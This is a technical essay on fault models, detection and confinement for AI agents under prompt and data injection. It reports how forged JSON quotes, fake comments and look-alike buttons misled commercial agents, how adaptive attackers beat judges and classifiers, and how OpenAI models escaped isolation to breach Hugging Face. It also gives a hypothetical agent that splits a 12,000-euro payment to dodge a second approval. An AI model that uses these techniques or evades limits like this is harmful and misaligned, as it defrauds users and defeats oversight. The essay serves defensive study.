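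Finally, the fault model must state how many faults the system tolerates and over what period. Suppose an attacker needs at least D days to compromise each further component, and the system repairs each one R days after its compromise. At most ⌈R/D⌉ components are then faulty at once, where the brackets mean rounding up. With D = 7 and R = 20, that is three. Slower repair raises the number, and so does a vulnerability that several components share. If one planted page misleads ten agents on the same morning, D is effectively zero and the formula no longer limits the number of faulty components.

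### What recent fault models assume

Several proposals from 2026 fill in parts of this scheme, and they differ most in what they assume the attacker can do. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) assumes the strongest attacker. It considers agents that operate Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. The attacker might control a log line or web page that the agent reads, a tool server it connects to, or a low-privilege account that can make requests of it. Once an injection succeeds, the attacker can choose all of the agent's later tool calls and their arguments.

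Under this assumption, designers don't need to estimate how often the language model resists attacks. The design instead depends entirely on the components that Podala Narasimha trusts: the Kubernetes control plane, the core of each machine's operating system, the software that runs and isolates programs, the policy engines, the identity provider and the gateway through which tool calls pass. Together, these form a much larger trusted part than a smart card. He reports no measured attack rates and evaluates the design by argument, so its assumption coverage remains unknown. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* also assumes a compromised agent and trusts the operating system, but it adds the useful condition that the monitoring and backup components run under a separate account and the agent has no legitimate way to write to them.

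*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a more limited attacker for agents that change engineering designs within one company. This attacker can induce unauthorized actions through prompts or outside content, replace parameters after a check has approved them, fake a tool's report of success, and give a wrong object the same name as the right one. The attacker cannot compromise the company's root identities, alter protected clocks, or edit the databases directly by bypassing every adapter (the software that connects the agent to engineering tools).

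The same fault model covers accidents such as confused units, duplicate jobs and outdated checkpoints. Some things do not count as facts under the model, including the agent's plans, a tool's return code and a matching name. If the system cannot read a fact that a decision requires, it puts the decision on hold.

Wang, Liu and colleagues do not assume that an adapter is trustworthy just because it is part of the control software, and their tests support this caution. In one test, an adapter reported a match even though the record already contained a fact that contradicted it. The same tests produced no hazardous changes in 29 cases. They interpret this result as conformance to a closed set of rules, not as a probability of safety.

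### A comparison with an injection-free agent

Dongol asks, more narrowly, what an injection adds to the information an attacker could already obtain from the agent. A definition that forbids all disclosure of private data would reject a calendar assistant designed to send the user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that carries out the same plan under the same runtime monitor (the part of the harness that allows or denies each request) but never obeys untrusted content.

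The definition starts with pairs of runs. For a run tr, Sec(tr) is the user's secret data, Act(tr) is what the attacker sends, and Obs(tr) is what the attacker observes. Two runs with secrets σ₁ and σ₂ form a leak if the attacker does the same thing in both and sees something different:

leak(tr₁, tr₂, σ₁, σ₂) ≜ Sec(tr₁) = σ₁ ∧ Sec(tr₂) = σ₂ ∧ Act(tr₁) = Act(tr₂) ∧ Obs(tr₁) ≠ Obs(tr₂)

Let O be the real agent with its monitor and V the reference agent with the same monitor. Runs_O and Runs_V are their completed runs, and tr[0] is the first state of a run. The relation corr holds between two starting states if they contain the same memory and the same trusted inputs. The real agent is relatively secure if

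∀ tr₁, tr₂ ∈ Runs_O, ∀ σ₁, σ₂: leak(tr₁, tr₂, σ₁, σ₂) ⟹ ∃ trv₁, trv₂ ∈ Runs_V: leak(trv₁, trv₂, σ₁, σ₂) ∧ corr(trv₁[0], tr₁[0]) ∧ corr(trv₂[0], tr₂[0])

The definition requires that if an attacker can tell two secrets apart using the real agent, the attacker could also do so using the reference agent, possibly with a different input. In the calendar example, a planted instruction to send the calendar is not a new leak, because a genuine meeting request would make the reference agent send it too. If the instruction also makes the real agent send a password reset code, the real agent violates the definition, because no request makes the reference agent send that code.

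Dongol checked the theory in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a proof, and proved or refuted the property for 25 small agents. The result covers every behaviour of the language model within a stated class, which no test on known attacks can do. But the definition compares only which secrets an attacker can tell apart using some input, and does not account for how much one input reveals. In Dongol's example, an agent tells a correspondent only whether a guess at a secret is right. If an injection makes the agent send the whole secret, it still counts as relatively secure, because a guess could already tell any two secrets apart. A monitor that denies every call also passes, so designers have to check separately that the agent can do its job.

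The proofs depend on seven assumptions about the software that runs the agent. For example, every tool call must pass through the monitor, and a new session must clear everything the language model retained from untrusted content. The fault model excludes agents whose language model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan to serve as a reference. It also excludes injections that make an agent act without disclosing any information.

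### A changed account number

Suppose a company's agent reads suppliers' emails, stores their bank details in memory and pays invoices after a manager approves them. An attacker posing as a supplier emails to say that it has changed banks and gives a new account number. The agent updates the supplier's record. Five weeks later the real supplier sends an invoice for 8,400 euros, the manager approves it, and the agent retrieves the stored number and pays the attacker.

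The email is the attack. The vulnerability is that the harness lets the language model replace bank details because of a message from an unverified sender. The false number in memory is the intrusion, an internal fault that lies dormant for five weeks. When the payment task retrieves it, the fault becomes active and produces an error, the wrong account in the draft payment. The failure occurs when the bank receives the order.

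One could also call the false record a latent error from the day the agent stored it, because the memory store has failed to keep correct details since then. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the first directs attention to the payment task and the second to an audit of the memory.

The agent used only operations it had the rights to perform, so this was an abuse of privilege. The attack also did not need a disguised instruction to an AI, since a hurried clerk might have believed the same email.

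Correct service for this agent could be specified as follows. The goal G is to pay each approved invoice once, for the approved amount, to the supplier's confirmed account, by the due date. The invariants I forbid payments to unconfirmed accounts and totals above the approved amount. The authorized actions A include reading mail, paying approved invoices and proposing a change of bank details, but not making that change. The budget B allows 50 tool calls per invoice and 20,000 euros a day.

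"Confirmed" needs a meaning that the attacker cannot influence. Let M(s, t) be the account for supplier s in the agent's memory at time t, and C(s, t) the account in a separate register, to which the agent cannot write. Two clerks must each telephone the supplier, at a number in the signed contract, before the register changes. A specification that requires payment to M(s, t) accepts the fraudulent payment. One that requires payment to C(s, t) makes it a failure. The original agent has no such register, and the need for one becomes clear only when the designers try to write the fault model:

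| Element | Supplier-payment agent |
|---|---|
| Parts that may be faulty | After reading outside mail, the language model may issue any call with any arguments. Context and memory may hold anything. The manager may approve what a misleading summary shows. |
| What the attacker can write | Any number of emails, including some from a supplier's own mailbox |
| What the attacker can read | The agent's replies and any money that arrives, but neither the memory nor the register |
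| Timing and repetition | The attacker can write just before a due date and try new wording after each failure. |
| Dormancy | At most 90 days, after which the harness deletes unconfirmed details |
| Spread | From email to context, memory, a later context and the draft payment, with no route into the register |
| Trusted components | The payment function, the register and the code that sends every payment through both, because all are small, reviewed and outside the agent's control |
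| Number and period | Any number of false emails and records, at most one deceived clerk in any 90 days, and no fault in a trusted component |

This fault model does not cover an attacker who deceives both clerks or takes over the supplier's telephone line. The designers might accept that gap for invoices of 8,400 euros but not for invoices of 8 million.

The recent proposals treat the example differently. Podala Narasimha would let the attacker choose the payment call and rely on the gateway to refuse it, which works only if the gateway checks the account against the register rather than the agent's memory. Wang, Liu and colleagues list a similar attack, in which the wrong object has the right name, as the false account has the supplier's name here. Dongol's definition does not apply, because a misdirected payment discloses no secret and because the memory carries untrusted content from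 one session to the next. Comparing payments instead of disclosures would not necessarily help, because an injection-free reference agent would also copy the false account number if the plan told it to copy account numbers from emails.

### An agent that exceeds its authority without an attacker

Now suppose nobody attacks. The payment function rejects any payment above 10,000 euros without a second approval. An approved invoice for 12,000 euros is due today, and the second approver is away. The agent makes two payments of 6,000 euros to the correct, confirmed account.

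The terms "attack" and "intrusion" do not apply here, but the rest of the chain does. The error is a plan to split the payment, and the failure is a payment of 12,000 euros without the second approval. An investigator could trace the fault to how training shaped the language model, or to a rule that limits each payment when its writers meant to limit each invoice.

The case also shows a mistake in the table. In the first entry, the language model can issue any call *after reading outside mail*, but this agent went wrong without any hostile mail, so that condition must be removed. A fault model that begins with hostile text does not cover this case. Podala Narasimha's does, because he lists benign failure, with no adversary present, beside the attacker's capabilities and applies the same controls to both.

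An agent's behaviour alone will often not be enough to identify the cause of a failure. Rubey and colleagues found that random bit flips raised the rate of harmful actions on the Agentic Misalignment benchmark in one of their three language models, with no consistent rise in the other two. When an agent oversteps its limits, the cause may therefore be its training, a hardware fault or an undetected injection.

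In a far more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's models circumvented the controls that isolated them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

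Avižienis and colleagues define malice by the objectives of humans, either developers or people who interact with the system. From Hugging Face's perspective, the event looks like an intrusion attempt in nearly every respect, since it came from outside during use and exploited vulnerabilities. But OpenAI's report, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". If no person had a harmful objective, the fault is nonmalicious by this definition. The taxonomy lists "other systems" among possible intruders, but calls them malicious entities and gives malicious software as the example. This leaves it unclear whether a system can be malicious when no person is.

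The taxonomy still covers the human decisions, as deliberate, nonmalicious faults. These are intended actions that turn out to be wrong, often trade-offs whose danger people recognize only after a failure. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, similarly argues in KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that switching off specific safeguards was a human decision and that talk of a rogue AI relieves the company of responsibility. In the same report, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University stresses that, as far as anyone can tell, the system carried out the hack by itself. They can both be right, because Cools is describing a cause at OpenAI and Shea-Blymyer is describing what reached Hugging Face.

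So the taxonomy can classify the incident as a nonmalicious fault at OpenAI that caused a nonmalicious external fault at Hugging Face. But the same class includes mistyped settings, so a designer who reads "nonmalicious" as "accidental" may estimate coverage from random faults. However, OpenAI concludes in its own report that capable agents can now "work around technical controls". Faults of this kind depend on the defence, as an adaptive attacker's do, regardless of anyone's intent.

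Before this incident, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had documented 44 cases in which agents acted deliberately against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A fault model for agents should therefore have one entry for human objectives, which matter for responsibility, and another for whether the source of the fault can observe a defence and try something else. With the second entry, the payment agent's designers would know to expect three payments of 4,000 euros after they prohibit two of 6,000.

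## Detecting and confining errors that an attacker tries to hide

Error detection always compares one thing with another. For example, a program can compute a short number, called a checksum, from a file and store it. If someone later alters the file, its new checksum won't match the stored one. A harness can protect an agent's memory this way, and it will catch an attacker who edits a record directly.

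A checksum won't catch a record that was already false when the agent stored it, such as the account number in the supplier-payment example. As Wang and colleagues note, whether a stored item is right depends on its source and meaning, which a checksum doesn't verify. To find such an error, a detector has to compare the item with something outside it, such as the user's request, the item's origin, an independent record or a rule about what the agent may do. To stay hidden, an attacker has to make the item pass that comparison too.

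### False data in a trusted place

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that relies on data that is intact but false. A tool's output usually mixes data from the tool itself with text from strangers. An email tool, for example, returns the sender's address, which the mail service supplies, and the body, which the sender can fill with anything. Punctuation such as quotation marks and braces separates the two. In a data injection attack, the attacker writes such punctuation into the body, followed by what looks like a second email from a colleague of the user. A language model may read the result as two emails, although an ordinary program would find only one with an odd body.

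Programmers stop similar attacks on databases by escaping, which marks a character so that the database treats it as plain text. This works because a database, unlike a language model, follows exact rules. When attackers forged quotation marks in JSON, a common format for structured data, six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted the attacker's value in 31 to 43 percent of attacks, even though the forged marks were escaped. With GPT-5.2, curly quotation marks and even dollar signs worked about as well.

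The attack also worked on commercial products. In one demonstration, a developer told a coding agent to apply only the fix that a project's maintainer recommended. An outsider had posted a comment containing a second comment, forged to look like the maintainer's, with a malicious command. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all ran the command. They ask for the user's approval first, but the explanation they show also treats the forged comment as the maintainer's. In another demonstration, a product review contained a fake "Read More" button with the same identifier as the page's real "Buy Now" button, and three web agents clicked it. The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

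In each case the agent still does what the user asked, but it acts on false premises. Choi and colleagues class the attack as a form of prompt injection, but it doesn't need an instruction to abandon the task, which is what most filters look for.

### Classifiers of incoming text

A classifier compares incoming text with patterns from earlier attacks before the text reaches the agent's model. Choi and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2, a classifier Meta released in 2025, on an agent running GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo. They added 108 data injections to the benchmark's 935 planted instructions. The classifier flagged 326 (35 percent) of the instructions and none of the data injections.

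Attackers don't need to forge punctuation to plant false data either. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) used a language model to generate 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in one clause. One version claims, for instance, that company policy has already authorized the user's email assistant to send acknowledgments. The other says only that an automated reply would be fine. They scored classifiers by how often each rated a random email of the first kind as more suspicious than a random email of the second, so guessing would score 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

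Better classifiers would not solve this problem, because the first email is an attack if the company didn't give that authorization, and the email doesn't show whether it did.

Developers can instead train the agent's own model to resist injections, as was done for SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model from 2025. When the user asked only for a summary, the ordinary Llama model still replied to 54 percent of the emails that contained a false claim of authority, and SecAlign replied to 88 percent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught SecAlign to resist particular wording, or to expect a simpler kind of attack. The training also weakened detection. Both models refused to act on 4,300 injections that people had written for a public challenge, but when the user asked for warnings about suspicious content, Llama reported 90 percent of them and SecAlign only 55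 percent.

### Contrary evidence in failed runs

A false belief often conflicts with something else the agent has read. In the trajectory study by Wang and colleagues, the median fault in the larger collection entered 18 percent of the way through the run. Of the 95 failed runs, 72 percent contained conflicting evidence before the failure, and in 32 runs that evidence was already there when the fault entered. Agents did not use the evidence in 88 percent of the runs that contained it. They never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

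An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs, or 31 percent. No response removed the false state completely, and only four removed part of it. Typically, a progress check detected that the agents were repeating themselves and prompted a new plan. The new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the repetition, so the repetition returned in another form.

A language model annotated the runs, but 88 of them came with human labels that allow a partial check. In 52 of those 88, the decisive mistake that humans labeled was within one step of where the model marked the fault's entry, although the decisive mistake and the fault's entry aren't quite the same thing. These runs were ordinary failures, not attack experiments. An attacker has a reason to remove evidence that contradicts the error or to forge evidence that agrees with it, so contradictions may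 be rarer in successful attacks.

### Judges that read the run

A judge is a second language model that reads the record of a run and checks whether it supports the agent's actions. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence would have caught the error in 74 percent of the failed runs, more than any other control they considered. They based the estimate on the transcripts and did not rerun the agents with a judge in place.

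In an attack, some of the record comes from the attacker. Choi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a judge that uses the whole context to decide whether an agent's actions fit the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 data injections and referred the other 14 to a human. It identified the injected data as the problem in only one of those 14 cases. Its explanations for the other 13 would have led the reviewer to look in the wrong place.

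The judge failed because the actions fit the request. If a user asks for the maintainer's fix and the record appears to contain one, running it looks correct. Additional judges help only if they don't all accept the same forgery. A judge could do better by looking up the comment's author on GitHub instead of reading the name in the transcript, because it would then use a fact that the attacker doesn't control.

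### Checks of actions against the user's task

The user's request is usually harder for an attacker to alter than the record of the run. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a second model to compare each proposed tool call with the request before the call runs. This checker receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a shortened history that gives the name, arguments and brief result of each earlier call, but not the raw web pages or emails.

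The checker tests, in order, whether this assistant should use the tool at all, whether the call serves one of the user's goals, and whether the arguments match the people and objects the user named. If a call fails a test, the agent receives a structured explanation and writes a new call from the shortened history, which leaves out the outside text. The harness runs the new call without a second check, so the safety of the retry depends on how clean the history is.

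Attack success fell to 0.65 percent, while the agent's performance on its intended tasks fell by 1.45 percent on average. Ying and colleagues tested only handwritten attacks, not optimized ones. Six of the seven attacks on AgentDojo were also weak, succeeding in less than 4 percent of cases even with no defence. The seventh succeeded in 45 percent.

A request often leaves out details that the checker needs for comparison. For example, "pay the attached invoice" contains no account number. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by expanding the request into a set of permitted steps. Its knowledge base records, for example, that sending a file may require finding and reading it first. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, that file may supply the payee and the amount but may not add new tasks. This limit stops a planted instruction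 to delete the user's mail, but it would not stop a false payee in the bill.

After an incident, AgentTracer starts from a tool call that an auditor already considers anomalous and traces the unauthorized calls back to the page or email that triggered them. Yao and colleagues tested it on 600 logs of successful attacks mixed with records of 9,000 ordinary tool calls. It recognized about 97 percent of the attacks as injections and found the exact point of entry in 94 percent.

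On logs without attacks, the comparison wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5 percent) and correctly flagged 25 other steps in which the agent had departed from the request with no attacker involved. The tests included no adaptive attacker. AgentTracer also relies on the agent's written reasoning to connect one call to the next, and an attacker who influences what the agent reads may influence that reasoning.

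### Tracking of origins and fixed rules

Data-flow tracking checks an action against the origins of the data behind it. The harness attaches a label to each item, such as "from an outside email", and copies the label to everything the agent derives from that item. It can then refuse to pay an account whose number carries that label, however normal the number looks. Tracking can also expose accidental errors. Among the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, recording the source of each fact was the most direct control for 20 runs, more than any other control. In most of these, the agent had made up a fact or a result, and a rule against storing claims without a source would have blocked it.

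Tracking misses an error when a label gets lost. In one system that Choi and colleagues tested, labels disappeared whenever a model extracted a value from a tool's output, a bug they reported to its developers. Labels can also spread too far. If everything the agent writes after reading one outside email inherits the email's label, the harness may have to block most of the agent's later actions. Correctly labeled content can still be false, for example if an attacker has taken over a real supplier's mailbox.

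Fixed rules check a call against limits set in advance, such as a list of permitted recipients. They don't depend on how persuasive a text is, but they miss errors in any argument that no rule covers. A limit on amounts, for instance, doesn't stop a small payment to the wrong account. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the rule-based system Progent cut successful data injections by more than half, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 86.5 to 81.4 percent.

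Another simple comparison uses secret random characters that the harness adds to field names, so that a forged field without them stands out. This stopped attacks that had to imitate a particular field, but a forged transaction could still get through when the agent was adding up a whole list.

### Rare attacks and repeated attempts

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let m be the share of inputs that are malicious, d the probability that the detector flags a malicious input, and f the probability that it flags a harmless one. The share of alarms that are real is then

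P(malicious | alarm) = md / (md + (1 − m)f)

If 1 input in 10,000 is malicious and a detector flags 99 percent of malicious inputs and 1 percent of harmless ones, about 0.98 percent of its alarms are real. Among a million inputs, it flags 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 harmless ones. A person who checks every alarm finds one attack for about every hundred false alarms and may stop reading carefully. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

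At a false-alarm rate of 3.5 percent per step, a live check of 9,000 ordinary calls would produce more than 300 false alarms. This is a reason to begin with a known incident, as AgentTracer does.

The same detector misses 1 percent of attacks, which looks small until the attacker tries again. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets past it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

and after 300 attempts it is about 0.95. Independence matters here. If the detector always gives the same answer to the same text, sending it 100 times is no better than sending it once, so the attacker has to vary the wording. If the attacker learns something from each refusal, the chance of success can rise faster than the formula predicts.

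### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured how much an attacker gains by adapting. They targeted an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 that its user had authorized only to read and summarize. An attacking model received the assistant's instructions and wrote an email meant to make the assistant send a reply. A judge model scored the result and explained what had worked, and the attacker then revised the email. The attacker made three independent attempts at each of 150 scenarios, with up to 15 rounds per attempt.

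The original emails succeeded in 0.67 percent of cases, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 96.7 percent of the scenarios. The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4 percent of cases, so knowledge of the target and a better strategy explain much of the gain, and repetition explains the rest. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message in which the user seemed to let the assistant handle such replies. The assistant recognized the claim of authority as an injection when it came in an original email, but treated the same claim as the user's own instruction when it came in the forged message.

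The best emails also worked on other models without further changes, succeeding in 63 percent of cases on GPT-5.4, 89 percent on GPT-5.2 and 93 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. However, the assistant's instructions told it to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user first. The results therefore show how well the models judged authority, but provide little evidence about a harness that requires confirmation.

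Tests of published defences gave similar results. Choi and colleagues designed data injection around an assumption that many defences share, that an attack must plant an instruction, but did not tune it against each defence. Across the defences they tested, which included Progent and other systems from 2025, planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7 percent of cases. Data injections succeeded in 22 to 50 percent, with one exception. The low rate for planted instructions is weak evidence that the defences helped, because the rate for GPT-5.2 without them was already only 0.2 percent.

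Adaptation is less effective when the attacker can't query the target. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used a model that repeatedly rewrites an injection in response to the agent's behaviour. On 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks, it succeeded in 45 percent of attacks on a small open model and about 5 percent on GPT-5. On a measure that uses four independent attempts, GPT-5's figure was 30 percent. The two measures must differ in more than the number of attempts, since four attempts at 5 percent each could give at most 20 percent. Injections optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. The models had no defence beyond their own training.

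### Confinement

Confinement limits what untrusted content can influence, whether or not the system recognizes it as hostile. In the extreme case, an agent picks an action from a fixed menu and never reads the result, so nothing in the result can redirect it, but such an agent can do very little. Design patterns researchers discussed in 2025 let outside content in but restrict its effects.

In one pattern, plan-then-execute, the agent writes a list of actions from the user's request before it reads anything from outside, and then follows the list. A hostile email can't add an action, but it can still supply a false argument for an action already on the list. Fixing the arguments in the plan leaves less room for this, but the plan then can't adapt to what the agent finds.

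Another pattern, the dual-LLM design, splits the work between two language models. The main model chooses the tool calls and reads only trusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but can't call tools. It places its results in variables, which the main model can pass to a tool without reading their contents.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds data-flow tracking and policies to this separation. Consider a user who asks an agent to send a report to the reviewer whom Bob names in his latest email:

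1. The main model, which has seen only the request, plans to fetch the email, extract an address, fetch the report and send it.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and puts an address into a variable. A planted order to delete the user's files achieves nothing, because the model that chooses the tools never reads it.
3. The harness labels the address as coming from Bob's email.
4. Before the report goes out, a policy compares the label with the action. It might allow any recipient from the user's contacts and require confirmation for anyone else.

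The attacker can still make the quarantined model return a false address, so protection against that error depends on the policy. Content can also influence an action without supplying any of its values. If the user asks the agent to archive a folder when an email reports that the project is over, the folder's name comes from the user, but whether the agent archives it depends on the email. CaMeL's strict mode also tracks this kind of influence, called an implicit flow.

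Choi and colleagues compared three versions of CaMeL with other defences on their 108 data injections:

| Defence | What it compares or restricts | Successful data injections |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | Nothing further | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Compares incoming text with known attack patterns | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Compares actions with the request, using the whole context | 45.4% |
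| IsolateGPT | Restricts the agent to a plan made in advance | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Compares field names with a secret | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Restricts which model reads untrusted content | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | Also compares data origins with policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | Compares calls with fixed rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also tracks implicit flows | 0% |

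The normal mode did little better than the version without policies because of the bug that lost labels. A confinement system therefore needs correct tracking code as well as a sound design. Strict mode stopped all 108 attacks, but no attacker had adapted to it, and this result is still compatible with a true success rate of almost 3 percent. In strict mode, the agent completed only 36.5 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 percent without the defence. Part of the difficulty is writing policies that are precise enough to permit legitimate work and that still apply if the agent changes its plan.

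### The argument that injections may always succeed

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this sort without also blocking some legitimate actions. They use "prompt injection" broadly, to include false claims as well as planted instructions. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and under what conditions it may pass. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same questions to an agent's actions.

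Take an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the context. Paying the refund is right if the head really approved it and wrong otherwise.
2. The agent can't verify some of these facts before it has to act.
3. An attacker can make the false case look exactly like the true one without contradicting anything the agent has verified.
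4. An agent that observes the same thing in both cases must act with the same probability in both.

Let w⁺ be the situation in which action a is appropriate and w⁻ the attack that produces the same observation o. The agent's policy π gives the action probability p = π(o, a) in both cases. The agent therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more.

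The mathematics is sound, and the first premise is hard to deny. The second and third depend on the deployment, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. If the agent can ask the head of department through a channel the attacker doesn't control, the two situations no longer look identical and the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem doesn't show how common such pairs of situations are. The claim that some will always remain rests on an informal argument that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each method of verification covers only some of them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict that this ambiguity will become more common as agents gain autonomy.

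Their own experiments suggest that many current failures are avoidable. They gave agents 100 email threads that each contained one request the user had authorized and one that would send a message outside the organization without approval. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorized message in 65 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user supplied one easily stated rule, that external messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12 percent for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

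Consistent with the theorem, a system can limit an attack's harm without recognizing the attack. For example, the harness can set p to zero for any refund whose only support is a claim in an email. It then treats true and false claims the same way, so the attack fails without anyone detecting it. As the theorem predicts, honest requests also have to wait until somebody confirms them.

Checking claims is often worth the expense, because accepting a false claim usually costs more than checking a true one. If a false refund loses 2,000 euros and a call to the head of department costs 5, checking every claim is cheaper than trusting every claim if more than 1 in 400 is false. An attacker can raise that share at will, which is another reason to check.

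Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that a defence which ignores all outside content would also ignore genuine approvals, and that agents often have to act on what other people tell them. The low completion rate of CaMeL's strict mode lends this objection some support. They propose that the model reason about context while a separate layer checks claims against reliable records, which would preserve more of the cases where acting on outside content is useful.

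Neither approach prevents harm that stays within the permitted limits. An agent allowed to book any hotel under 200 euros can still choose one with forged reviews.

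## Redundancy when copies can fail together

Other agents might catch a mistake such as choosing a hotel with forged reviews. If five agents examine the choice separately and three must approve it, a single misled agent can't make the booking. For this to work, the agents that are working correctly must reach the same decision even when the others lie to them, and no more than two of the five can go wrong at once.

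### Agreement among members who may lie

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), describe generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some of them may be traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and a solution must meet two conditions:

- IC1: All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- IC2: If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

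The generals combine their opinions by taking turns as commander, each sending his opinion to the others. All loyal generals then hold the same list of opinions and can apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote. If the generals simply told one another their opinions and counted, a traitor could say "attack" to one and "retreat" to another, and two loyal generals might count different majorities. A compromised agent could likewise tell the payment agent that a manager approved an invoice and tell the bookkeeping agent that the manager rejected it.

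Three parties cannot tolerate even one traitor if messages are "oral", which means that the sender fully controls what they contain. Suppose lieutenant A receives the order "attack", and lieutenant B tells A that the commander said "retreat". Two situations fit what A has seen:

1. The commander is loyal and B is lying. IC2 requires A to attack.
2. The commander is the traitor. He sent "attack" to A and "retreat" to B, and B is reporting truthfully.

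A cannot tell the two situations apart, so A must attack in both. By the same reasoning, B must obey a "retreat" order whatever A reports. In the second situation, two loyal lieutenants therefore act differently, which violates IC1. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such algorithms are often wrong, but a rigorous proof confirms this one.

Unforgeable signatures remove the difficulty because they let a lieutenant prove what he received. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, A and B show them to each other and both fall back on an agreed default. Signed messages make the problem solvable for any number of traitors.

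### Where 3f + 1 comes from

The result for three parties extends to larger groups. Suppose an algorithm allowed 3f generals to cope with f traitors. Three parties could then each simulate f generals and run the algorithm. One traitor among the three would control only f simulated generals, which the algorithm tolerates, so the three parties could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Coping with f traitors therefore takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

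Four generals can reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each takes the majority of his three values. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has at least two correct values, so the majority is correct. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different values, all three lieutenants end up with the same set of values and reach the same result. With more traitors, the lieutenants must also relay the reports they receive from each other. The number of messages rises from 9 for four generals and one traitor to 156 for seven generals and two traitors.

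Signatures do not remove the bound when messages can arrive arbitrarily late. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, presented an algorithm that was fast enough for real systems. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give its assumptions: servers sign their messages, but the attacker controls f servers, knows the protocol, and can delay and reorder messages to everyone. With n servers, nobody can wait for more than n − f replies, because the f faulty servers may never answer. But the silent servers may be honest and slow, in which case f of the replies come from faulty servers. The honest replies must outnumber these:

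n − 2f > f, so n > 3f

A trusted component can lower the requirement, as in the hybrid fault models described earlier. If a small trusted payment function collects signed votes, the agents don't need to agree with one another. The function needs only a correct majority, which 2f + 1 validators provide as long as it receives every vote.

Machines can agree to carry out a harmful command. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, give the example of a database agent that finds a backup directory called "active". The agent takes the name to mean backups in progress and deletes the contents, which are the database's only active restore points. A Byzantine agreement protocol would carry out this deletion on every machine.

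### A limit that a patient attacker can outlast

A system of four replicas that tolerates one faulty replica gives weak protection if it runs for years. An attacker who needs three months to compromise each replica will control two of them after six months, unless somebody notices. Adding replicas only delays the point at which the attacker controls more of them than the system can tolerate.

*Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) describes a system that recovers its replicas regularly. According to a patent on the method, *Byzantine fault tolerance*, this doesn't require identifying which replicas have failed or come under attack, so it also works against an intruder who raises no alarm. The limit f applies to each "window of vulnerability", so the system tolerates any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the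 replicas become faulty within one window. With four replicas and a window of a week, an attacker could compromise one replica every week for a year without causing a failure, as long as two are never faulty together.

Castro and Liskov acknowledge that an attacker can lengthen the window with a denial-of-service attack, but they add that the system can detect such attacks and respond.

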